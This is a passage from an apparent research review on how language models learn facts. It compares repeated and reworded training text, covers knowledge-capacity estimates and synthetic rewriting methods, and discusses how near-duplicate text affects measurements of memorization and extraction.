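Zucchet and colleagues explain this by noting that training sends the error on a predicted word back through the connections that supplied the information for it. The error changes what the network stores about a person if those connections lead to the person's name, but otherwise it mostly changes irrelevant things. Learning therefore speeds up once the connections to the name have formed.

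The swap shows that the attention patterns affect how fast the network learns, which no probe could show. It doesn't show that the path to the name is what matters. For that, the researchers rely on their observation that attention to the name rose during the plateau, an analysis they call "purely correlational". They also mention that the plateau might occur because a network must see several biographies of a person before it can learn that the facts belong to that person. Both explanations could be true.

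In a separate comparison, Zucchet and colleagues also found that random sentence order was crucial for learning, along with some variety in wording. Every sentence in their biographies contained the person's full name, so the name was always close to the answer. Even so, other facts in a fixed position seem to have been an easier cue than the name.

Training on a small group of people first and on everyone later increased the total knowledge at the end of training, especially with large populations, so the path seems to carry over to new people.

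But a network with a good path can still lose the facts it has stored. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a network on new people only, its knowledge of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network without attention layers behaved similarly, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to hold many of the facts. Mixing in biographies of the earlier people reduced the final loss of knowledge but not the initial drop.

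This differs from the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues observed in finished models, where forgotten facts often kept much of their gain in probability.

### How far the weights move

To see how varied text affects a model's weights, Lee and colleagues compared the feed-forward weights of their 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. They measured how far the weights had moved, how much their direction had changed and how concentrated the change was.

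Training on the source documents and nine paraphrases changed the weights most. Adding auxiliary views to that mix reduced the change, but the weights still changed more than when the model trained on repeated copies of the source alone. In every condition, the middle and final layers changed most. Compared with repetition, auxiliary views increased the change in those layers and reduced it in layers 16 to 24. In the 1-billion-weight model, which gained little from auxiliary views, the weights changed slightly less than with repetition almost everywhere.

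Lee and colleagues interpret the smaller movement as compression. In their view, a model trained on many paraphrases changes its weights to fit surface wording, while auxiliary views help it form a more general representation that requires fewer changes.

A small change in the weights isn't by itself evidence of a general representation, because repeated copies changed the weights least and yet didn't produce the best learning. A simpler explanation for the small change under repetition is that text the model already predicts well produces small updates. The weights also kept changing after about step 50, when performance had stopped improving, so some of the change had nothing to do with learning the documents.

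In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, however, repeating one sentence changed the weights more than varied examples did. This may be because they taught one fact at a time, without the ordinary text that Lee and colleagues mixed into every batch. Either way, the size of the weight change is a poor measure of how well a model has learned something. The shift between layers is more specific to auxiliary views, but nobody has yet tested whether it causes the better scores, for example by freezing those layers.

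### Whether rewording uses up storage

In a later study, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a model can store. They found that forty rewrites of a fact don't take up forty times as much room, which they would if the model had to store every version of the text.

They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A person's facts in their data amount to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The capacity ratio is the number of bits a model has learned per weight:

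$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_1}} + N \log_2 \frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of facts and $P$ the number of weights. The model's average losses on names and facts are $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. If the model predicts every fact perfectly, $\ell_2$ is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits, but large losses reduce the count.

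Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on facts about up to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored more than 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best models stored more than 1 bit per weight.

Limited capacity does not explain the failures on fixed biographies. The names and facts of 100,000 people come to about 5.8 million bits. Even at 1 bit per weight, a model with 124 million weights could store more than 20 times that amount.

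To test the effect of rewording, Allen-Zhu and Li compared three kinds of data at 1,000 exposures:

| Biographies of each person | Passes over each text | Best capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New wording and order at every exposure | At most about one | Above 2 bits per weight |
| One fixed text | 1,000 | About 2, slightly lower |
| Forty versions written by Llama 2 | 25 | About 2, slightly lower |

Rewording therefore used no extra capacity and may have saved a little. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models trained on a fixed text waste some capacity on its sentence structure. The Llama versions probably scored lower because they contain irrelevant details, usually different in each version, which also take up capacity.

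The choice of six templates and their order contains about 43 bits, almost as much as the facts. If a model stored all of that for every person, its capacity for names and facts would fall by about 40 percent, but it fell only slightly. Models near their limit may therefore leave much of the wording unlearned, or 2 bits per weight may not be a limit on everything a model can store.

A model can store facts without being able to answer questions about them. After fine-tuning, a model trained on varied biographies could answer questions about nearly everything it had stored, though accuracy dropped somewhat in models at the limit of their capacity. A model trained on fixed biographies had almost the same capacity but could answer almost none of the questions.

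The ratio of 2 bits per parameter also depends on clean data. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, far too many to learn. The rest was the useful biographies. After 100 exposures to these, the model's capacity for them was about 20 times lower than without the extra text. Even after 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures on clean data. When each useful biography began with a special token, capacity after 100 exposures was only 2 times lower. When the extra text instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, capacity did not fall.

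"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" estimates that a 7-billion-weight model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. This estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models trained on invented facts, each seen 1,000 times. Many facts in a real training set appear far less often.

The experiments also indicate that attention layers can store facts, although this role is usually attributed to feed-forward layers. At 1,000 exposures, models without feed-forward layers reached nearly the same capacity as models with them, though at 100 exposures removing these layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Lee and colleagues measured only feed-forward weights, so they may have missed part of what changed.

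### What rewriting can add by deduction

Auxiliary texts do more than shortcuts can explain. EntiGraph's texts, for example, supply links that the source only implies. Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process to explain why accuracy kept improving as the amount of text grew.

The model treats a document as a set of links between entities. A language model that trains on the document memorizes every link the document states and infers no others. The rewriter repeatedly picks a random ordered pair of entities and searches for a chain of stated links from the first to the second. If it finds one, it writes a text that links the first entity directly to every other entity on the chain, and the language model memorizes those links too. Otherwise, it writes nothing.

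Take four entities, A, B, C and D. The source links A to B and B to C, and doesn't link D to anything. There are 12 ordered pairs, and the language model starts with 2 of them. When the rewriter picks A and C, it finds the chain through B and adds the link from A to C. No other pick adds anything new, so knowledge can rise from 2 to at most 3 of the 12 pairs, and no amount of rewriting adds a link to D. After $t$ picks, the expected share of known links is

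$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{2}{12} + \frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^t\right)$$

After 12 picks, the chance that the missing link has appeared is about 65 percent.

Now suppose that the source also links C to D. The language model starts with 3 links, and the rewriter can add three more, from A to C, A to D and B to D. A text about A and D also links A to C, since C lies on the chain between them. Two of the 12 possible picks therefore supply the link from A to C, but only one supplies each of the others:

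$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{3}{12} + \frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \left(\frac{10}{12}\right)^t\right) + \frac{2}{12}\left(1 - \left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^t\right)$$

One extra sentence in the source has raised the ceiling from 3 pairs to 6. The new links also arrive at different speeds, so the curve is a mixture of exponentials. For larger documents, Yang and colleagues give the general form

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

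where $p$ is the share of links known at the start and $C$ the share that rewriting can add. The missing links fall into groups, with $\mu(k)$ the share of them in group $k$ and $a_k$ the chance that a single pick supplies a particular link in that group. As $t$ grows, the sum shrinks to zero and accuracy approaches $p + C$. Links that lie on many chains arrive early and the others late, which is why the curve rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off.

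The ceiling depends heavily on how well connected the source is. Yang and colleagues analyze large random graphs in which each entity has an average of $\lambda$ outgoing links, with $\lambda$ greater than 1. Almost all the links that rewriting can add run between entities in the well-connected part of the graph, and their share of all pairs is

$$C = (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho - 1)}$$

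where $\rho$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the chains starting from an entity soon die out. With an average of 1.5 links, rewriting can eventually supply about 34 percent of all pairs, and with 3 links about 88 percent.

The general formula closely fits the measured accuracy of EntiGraph up to 455 million tokens. This is only modest support for the formula, because a mixture of exponentials can fit many curves that rise more and more slowly. Accuracy was still rising when the experiment ended, so the data don't test the predicted ceiling.

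A real rewriter doesn't have to follow these rules. Given "A employs B", it can write that B works for A, but the mathematical model treats this as a separate link and can never add it. In the first example, reversing links would raise the maximum from 3 pairs to 6. A rewriter may also add facts about D that it learned in training or made up. The maximum therefore applies only to what follows from the source by chaining links in their stated direction.

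The mathematical model also can't explain why rewording a stated fact helps. It assumes that one reading is enough to learn a link, so neither a copy nor a paraphrase can add anything afterward. In the invented biographies, every attribute except the work city was independent of the others, which left almost nothing to deduce. Even so, rewording and reordering the biographies took language models from failing most questions to answering nearly all of them. Competition between the name and other cues is a much better explanation for facts like Anya's major.

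## Evidence from full-scale training runs and web corpora

Developers of large models also choose between repeating good text and rewriting it. Their few published comparisons suggest that varied wording has a much smaller effect than it did in experiments with invented biographies.

### Ten passes or ten rewritings

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test in which the developers trained an early checkpoint on the same knowledge text in three ways. They then measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one checkable answer each.

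| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw wiki text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing of each text | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrasings of each text | 1 | 28.94% |

The model had ten exposures to each text in all three conditions, so the number of exposures can't explain the differences. Ten rephrasings beat ten copies of the original by 5.18 points. A single rephrasing repeated ten times beat the copies by 3.63 points, or 70 percent of that gain, so going from one rephrasing to ten added only 1.55 points.

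Most of the gain may therefore come from better text. The rewriting model could drop clutter, write in full sentences and state things more directly. "Raw wiki-text" may even mean pages that still contain their formatting codes, which any rewriting would remove.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of quality and variety, though. If a checkpoint was trained on web text, its training data probably included much of this material already, in which case even a single rephrasing gave it a second version. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the second version of a biography brought most of the benefit. The last 1.55 points may also reflect more than varied wording, because a rewriting model leaves some facts out, and a fact missing from one version can appear in another.

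The developers give no error bars, but the size of the benchmark allows an estimate. SimpleQA has at least 3,449 questions, since Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, selected that many with a source in Wikipedia. With accuracy $p$ near 0.27, the standard error of one score is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{3449}} \approx 0.0076$$

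or 0.76 points. For the difference between two independent scores it is about 1.1 points. The 3.63-point gain is more than three times that, but the 1.55-point gain is only about one and a half times. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because all three models answered the same questions. If two models differed in correctness on 10 to 20 percent of them, the standard error of the difference would be 0.5 to 0.8 points, and 1.55 would be two to three times as large. None of this covers the variation between one training run and another. The benefit of extra versions is probably real here, but it could be close to zero.

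Ten passes is also a hard test for raw text. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) cites an earlier finding that repeated data works as well as new data for up to four passes, and that repeating it further doesn't help.

In practice, Moonshot AI rephrased each corpus at most twice, which is consistent with its results, where the first rephrasing brought most of the gain. It also lists factual errors and unintended toxicity as unsolved problems with large-scale rephrasing.

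### Facts that rewriting leaves out

A newer comparison found almost no benefit from ordinary rewriting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, continued training a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model and a 32-billion-weight model on text based on 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. One condition used WRAP, a 2024 method in which a language model rewrites passages in several styles. In their own method, a language model first breaks each article into single facts, 312.7 million in all, and then writes summaries, continuations, rewrites and questions around selected facts. The tests included PopQA, which covers facts about both well-known and obscure subjects.

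| Training text | SimpleQA, 7B | PopQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 32B | PopQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.63% | 23.06% | 5.94% | 29.17% |
| Raw articles | 3.90% | 25.23% | 6.97% | 31.96% |
| Rewritten passages (WRAP) | 3.99% | 25.74% | 7.10% | 32.46% |
| Texts written fact by fact | 5.63% | 29.80% | 9.11% | 37.22% |

In the smaller model, the SimpleQA gap between raw and rewritten articles is only a few questions. On two other tests, training on the raw articles gave slightly better results than training on the rewritten ones.

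Repetition may explain why Moonshot AI saw a larger gain. The runs on rewritten articles used 20 billion tokens. If the run on raw articles was equally long, it went through each article fewer than five times, since the median article has 612 tokens and the average must be higher. So few repeats may do too little harm for rewriting to make much difference.

Rewriting also loses some facts. Wang and colleagues had a language model check which facts from an article survived in the synthetic text. WRAP's versions kept 73.0 percent of them, but only 61.2 percent for articles with 100 or more facts. Minor characters, table rows and exact dates were the most likely to disappear. Writing fact by fact preserved 85.1 percent. WRAP's passages thus matched the originals despite lacking about a quarter of their facts, which suggests that models learned the remaining facts somewhat better from the rewritten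 text.

One pair of conditions comes close to isolating the effect of variety. Both used only questions and answers, with the same total number of tokens and the same facts. The 7-billion-weight model scored 25.72 percent on PopQA when each fact had one question, and 27.03 percent when a fact could have two differently worded questions. The full mixture of formats raised the score to 29.80 percent, so the other kinds of text added about twice as much as the second wording. The method's inventors ran these tests, but the results agree with what Lee and colleagues found about auxiliary views.

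### A model that plans its own studying

Lin and colleagues at Meta developed Active Reading, in which a model generates its own study strategies for each document, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing analogies or quizzing itself. They used two versions of the prompt, one for general strategies and one for preparing for a particular kind of test, such as a trivia competition.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the Wikipedia articles behind the 3,449 SimpleQA questions and, separately, on the company filings behind FinanceBench, a financial question-answering test. They generated roughly 4 billion words with each rewriting method.

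| Training text | SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source | FinanceBench, finding information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42% | 3.93% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 18.43% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 43.87% |
| Questions and answers | 47.87% | 44.23% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33% | 66.18% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.25% | 61.49% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.85% | 84.71% |

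Paraphrasing clearly beat repetition on both tests, but on the Wikipedia questions its gain was only a third of that from general Active Reading. Adding more paraphrases also soon stopped improving accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model runs out of ways to paraphrase the same document. Tang and colleagues found a much smaller gap on SQuAD, where paraphrases scored within four points of Active Reading. SQuAD has short passages and ordinary questions, while SimpleQA uses questions chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

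Missing answers don't seem to explain the gap. Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that each method's texts contained the answers to most of them. The questions and answers had the best coverage, yet models learned less from them than from Active Reading's texts. Active Reading's texts also shared less wording with one another, which fits the idea that variety matters. But the strategies change a text's content and purpose as well as its wording, so this comparison is weak evidence about wording alone.

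The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on texts it had generated itself (66.25 percent) than after training on texts generated by a stronger 70-billion-parameter model (62.26 percent).

### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

The articles in that experiment make up about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. They fixed this by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in far more ordinary pretraining text. The number of training steps on the target articles stayed at 5,000. As those articles' share of the data fell from 80 to 2.5 percent, accuracy first dropped, then recovered.

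The researchers don't know why the ordinary text helps. The weaker models in between gave plausible wrong answers. When asked who received a certain engineering award in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year. Such a model seems to have learned which names go with the award but not which year goes with each name.

The new text for the final model, WikiExpert, came from expanding 6 million articles into a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 tokens per article. The model trained on this text four times, along with an equal amount of ordinary text. Its SimpleQA score rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, above the 17.1 percent of a Llama model with 405 billion weights. The gains were smaller on tests of more common facts, such as TriviaQA, where its score rose from 64.3 to 68.5 percent. The model also got worse at some other skills, and its score on a programming test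 fell from 48.0 to 39.4 percent.

WikiExpert shows that varied rewriting can work on an entire encyclopedia, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from variety because Lin and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on raw or paraphrased Wikipedia for 8 trillion tokens.

### Rephrased web text

Most rewriting of pretraining data is meant to improve general quality, not to teach a chosen set of facts. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, WRAP established the practice in 2024 by having fairly small models rephrase web pages, which made pretraining more than three times faster. The company's own method raised the average score of a 1-billion-weight model on 14 benchmarks from 50.7 to 57.4 percent, but none of these benchmarks requires the model to produce a fact from memory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the gain was 4.0 points,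 part of which may have come from rewriting better web pages than those in the baseline.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different data mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster in long runs, and the best share of rephrased text settled near 30 percent. However, loss on general text is a poor guide to factual knowledge because few of the tokens are names or dates.

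Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, offer more direct evidence. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and tested them on TriviaQA, among other benchmarks.

| Form of the rewritten half | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 11.62 |
| Textbook-style restatement | 10.45 |
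| List of facts | 11.52 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 11.77 |
| Questions and answers | 12.03 |
| Tutorial | 14.42 |
| Math problem with solution | 14.50 |
| Table with one question and answer | 15.45 |

Plain paraphrase made almost no difference to trivia scores. Tables, tutorials and math problems did much better. Practice with questions doesn't obviously explain these gains, because the format with the most questions gained little. The choice of source text mattered about as much as the rewriting. Ultra-FineWeb, a different collection of web text, scored 14.62 without any rewriting.

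Replacing the half of the data that was original text with more rewritten text lowered the TriviaQA score for all four new formats. For tables, it fell from 15.45 to 12.00. Averaged over all benchmarks, the best share of rewritten text was between 60 and 80 percent, about twice what Kang and colleagues recommend. The two studies used different kinds of rewriting and different measures, so there is probably no single best share.

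Niklaus and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than consistent formatting. Of 10,000 math problems written by a Qwen 3 model, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and models trained on its texts did worse than those trained on the more varied and error-prone output of SmolLM2. But Gemma 3's output had almost as many different openings as SmolLM2's (1,857 against 1,897), and training on it gave scores much closer to Qwen's than to SmolLM2's. SmolLM2 was also trained on rewriting, which may matter more than the diversity of its output.

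Two other studies support the distinction between rewording a text and changing its format. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), removing reformatted texts from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model reduced its world-knowledge score by 4.6 percent, while removing rephrased texts mainly hurt language understanding. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) reports that rewriting good Portuguese text improved the overall results of a 7-billion-parameter model but slightly lowered some general-knowledge scores, perhaps because the rewriter distorted facts.

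### Counting documents on the web

Researchers can also study which facts a model has learned without changing its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25 percent on questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55 percent on those with about 10,000.

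The counts of relevant documents are rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained some of it. People who could see the background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts are not inherently harder.

To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. This removed about 30 percent of the training text. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, most of which the first model had also gotten wrong.

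That experiment shows that the documents matter, but not whether the effect comes from their number or their variety, because deleting every document about Dante's birthplace removes both. The counting method also doesn't merge copies, so a thousand reprints of one article count the same as a thousand independent articles.

Statistics can't easily separate the two, because well-known facts have both more mentions and more different ones. Suppose that accuracy depends on the number of documents $N$ and the number of distinct versions $V$:

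$$A = a + b\log_{10} N + c\log_{10} V$$

Suppose also that distinct versions grow with the total as $V = N^{0.8}$, so that 10,000 documents contain about 1,600 versions. Then

$$A = a + (b + 0.8c)\log_{10} N$$

and the data reveal only the sum $b + 0.8c$. BLOOM gained about 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents. That result fits a world where only frequency counts ($b = 10$, $c = 0$) and one where only variety counts ($b = 0$, $c = 12.5$) equally well.

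Facts that are common in one web corpus tend to be common in others, so looking at a different corpus doesn't help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same questions across five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Wang and colleagues' results for subjects of different popularity are ambiguous in the same way. Their fact-by-fact texts raised the 7-billion-weight model's PopQA accuracy from 25.1 to 38.2 percent for subjects with under 100 monthly Wikipedia page views, but lowered it slightly, from 50.6 to 49.9 percent, for those with over 10,000. The model's earlier training data presumably already mentioned the popular subjects often and in many forms, and either the repetition or the variety could explain why more text didn't help.

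A newer paper, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, reports that the link between frequency and recall appears early in training and grows stronger, but it uses overall frequency, which does not distinguish paraphrases from copies. No published study appears to have separated distinct documents from copies in a real web corpus and compared their effects on factual accuracy. Behnia and colleagues could vary the number of contexts per fact because they built their own data.

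Researchers could do something similar with real text by adapting Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment. They would replace the documents relevant to a question with copies of a single document that states the answer, instead of deleting them. The number of exposures would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would come from losing the other documents' wording and context.

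## What repetition and rewording do to estimates of memorization

Researchers who study privacy and copyright usually count copies of a passage rather than documents about a fact, and test whether a model can recite the passage rather than answer a question. These tests cover only exact wording, but people often quote the results as estimates of how much of a model's training data it has memorized.

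### Counting exact continuations

Carlini, Lee and colleagues set out the standard version of the recitation test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They give the model the beginning of a training passage and have it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. The ending counts as extractable if the model produces it exactly.

Carlini and colleagues applied the test to the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and were trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books and code. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage (about 25 words), and the model had to produce all 50 correctly. Passages with hundreds of copies are rare, so they sampled equal numbers of passages from each range of copy counts.

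In this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Given 150 tokens of context, the model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6 percent of the passages that occurred 100 times. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. These models date from 2021, so the trends matter more now than the percentages.

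A model can sometimes continue a passage correctly without having memorized it. GPT-2, which was trained on different web text, still completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Estimates of memorization also depend heavily on what counts as a match. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8 percent of outputs matched the passage's own ending, but 32.6 percent occurred somewhere in The Pile.

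### What deduplication removed

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues tested whether removing copies from training data reduces recitation. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on three versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. The first was unchanged, the second left out near-duplicate documents, and the third left out repeated strings of 50 tokens. When generating text without a prompt, the models trained on deduplicated data recited about a tenth as much training text as those trained on the unchanged version.

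Carlini and colleagues later prompted the same models with passages from C4 and found a smaller effect. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the ordinary model reproduced 3.6 percent and the model trained without repeated strings reproduced 1.2 percent. Deduplication didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies. Even after deduplication, passages with at least 408 original copies were easier to extract than those with fewer.

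If deduplication had left one copy of everything, the original number of copies should hardly have mattered. Carlini and colleagues suspect that it missed near-copies. For example, hundreds of companies might publish the same 100-token legal notice, each inserting its own name about every 40 tokens. No two versions would share 50 consecutive tokens, so a program that looks for repeated 50-token strings would keep them all, and the model would train on almost the same notice hundreds of times. Widely copied passages probably have the most variants of this kind, which would explain why deduplication fails for them in particular.

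Carlini and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some highly repeated text may simply be easy to predict. In their experiments with T5, a Google model that fills in missing words, passages with about 140 copies were easier to complete than passages with somewhat more copies. Most of the 140-copy passages consisted mainly of whitespace.

### How much a near-copy counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, directly measured the effect of near-copies, or fuzzy duplicates. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each with Llama 2. They inserted 100 passages into public-domain books, each as one exact copy and nine altered versions, and held back the other 100. They then trained a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights on the books for one pass.

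The researchers measured memorization with membership inference, which here means guessing which passages had been in the books. They based the guesses on the ratio between the trained model's loss on each original passage and Llama 2's loss on it. They scored the guesses by how often an inserted passage ranked above a held-back one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then repeated the training with one to ten exact copies of each passage, and looked for the number of exact copies $\nu$ that gave the same score as the altered versions. The value of one altered version, as a fraction of an exact copy, is

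$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{9}$$

The 1 is the exact copy that every set includes. In one run with ten tokens replaced in each altered version, the score matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so each altered version was worth $(6.36 - 1)/9$, or about 0.60 of an exact copy. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Change to each altered version | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 5 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
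| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.70 |
| Blocks shuffled until 10% of token pairs changed order | about 0.53 |

Models from Google, Microsoft and Meta behaved similarly. The model also combined pieces of a passage despite the noise between them. The 20-token blocks were worth 0.83 of a copy when a single random token stood between them, but only 0.48 when they were scattered through the training data.

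Recognizing a passage is easier than reciting it, so Shilov and colleagues also had a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights continue each passage from its first 50 tokens. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the continuations scored 0.34 after ten exact copies, 0.20 after one exact copy and nine versions with ten tokens replaced, and 0.11 after a single copy. Near-copies make recitation more likely, though even ten exact copies rarely produced a full recitation in this test.

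### Same meaning, different words

The replacement tokens in the table were plausible in context because another language model had proposed them. When Shilov and colleagues used random tokens instead, the value of a version with ten replacements fell from 0.65 to 0.54. With fifteen plausible replacements, it was 0.52, so keeping the sentence sensible mattered less than keeping five more of the original tokens.

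They then had three language models paraphrase the passages freely:

| Paraphrases written by | Value relative to an exact copy | Single tokens shared with the original | Four-token strings shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 37 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 56 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 29 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording added more to memorization of the original string. A version with 20 random tokens in it, which would hardly make sense to a reader, added as much as GPT-4o's paraphrases. Most of a paraphrase's effect on memorization therefore seems to come from the words it copies. The replacement experiment suggests that meaning also has some effect, and three rewriters are too few to prove that overlap explains everything.

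Shilov and colleagues measured only how well models remembered the original passages. They didn't test the kind of question that rewording helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models to answer, so their results don't show that paraphrases teach few facts. Paraphrases can therefore greatly improve a model's ability to answer questions even when they add very little to what it recites.

Larger models may respond more to meaning than the models in these tests, which had at most 2.7 billion weights and had all finished pretraining before they were trained on the passages. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, including translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. In their account, a second version is redundant because it teaches a capable model little it hasn't already learned from the first.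 A redundant text can still fail to help the model recite another text word for word, so the two results are compatible.

### Near-copies in real training data

SlimPajama is a 627-billion-token collection whose developers had removed nearly half of the original data as duplicate documents. It still contains more than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens that occur at least 1,000 times each. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5 percent of the collection for variants and extrapolated to the rest.

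An average sequence had about 4,000 additional versions that differed by at most 14 edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a token. If each counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they count as about 2,400, more than twice the number of exact copies the sequence actually had. This assumes that values measured with nine altered versions still hold for thousands. At up to 50 edits, the number of versions rose above 25,000. Wikipedia articles about French communes are one source of such text, since they follow a template and change only the name and a few details.

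Removing every version that shared a 50-token string with the original would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. In an earlier experiment, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024, *Mosaic Memory*) replaced four evenly spaced tokens in each altered version of a 100-token passage. The longest string that any two versions shared averaged 41 tokens, too short for the usual filter to catch. The membership score fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, while a single copy of the passage scored 0.59.

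In the same paper they looked for near-copies in The Pile, which Carlini and colleagues had used. Among sequences that occur between 32 and 1,024 times, almost 30 percent had at least one variant with four or fewer tokens replaced. For one sequence in ten, such variants outnumbered the exact copies. If Carlini and colleagues counted 32 copies of such a sequence, it might also have 32 variants. With each variant counting as 0.8 of a copy, the sequence would behave as if it had about 58 copies. Studies that count only exact copies therefore probably overestimate how much each copy contributes.

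Near-copies also make it harder to tell whether a model trained on a given text. Many definitions count a text as part of the training data only if some string of tokens matches exactly. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes the pitfalls of such definitions, under which a model can reproduce a passage that doesn't count as part of its training data.

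### Reciting and answering in the same model

We can sort what a model has read into four groups by testing whether it can recite the text and whether it can answer questions about it. Three of the examples below come from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

| | Answers new questions | Fails new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recites the text | One fixed biography per person, with questions about other people mixed into pretraining | One fixed biography per person, with no questions until afterward |
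| Doesn't recite the text | New wording and sentence order at every exposure | A detail that one web page mentions once |

An exact-match test would count both models in the top row as having memorized nearly everything, although the second failed most questions. It would report almost no memorization for the lower-left model, whose training data never repeated a text in the same form. The test would therefore overestimate what the second model can reveal when asked and underestimate what the lower-left model can.

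The invented biographies were a special case, but *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured both abilities in models trained mostly on ordinary web text. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other material into this text, and randomly chose whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web documents that overlapped heavily with the insertions, so near-copies should distort these copy counts much less than those from The Pile.

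Each of the synthetic biographies lists nine details, including a birthplace, a university, an email address and a random identifier. After 16 identical copies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens got nearly every detail right when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. The identifiers are an extreme case because the models could choose the right one from a list and produce it when given all the preceding text, but couldn't produce it from the name. An exact-match test would count those identifiers as memorized, although a user who knew only the name could not get them by prompting with it.

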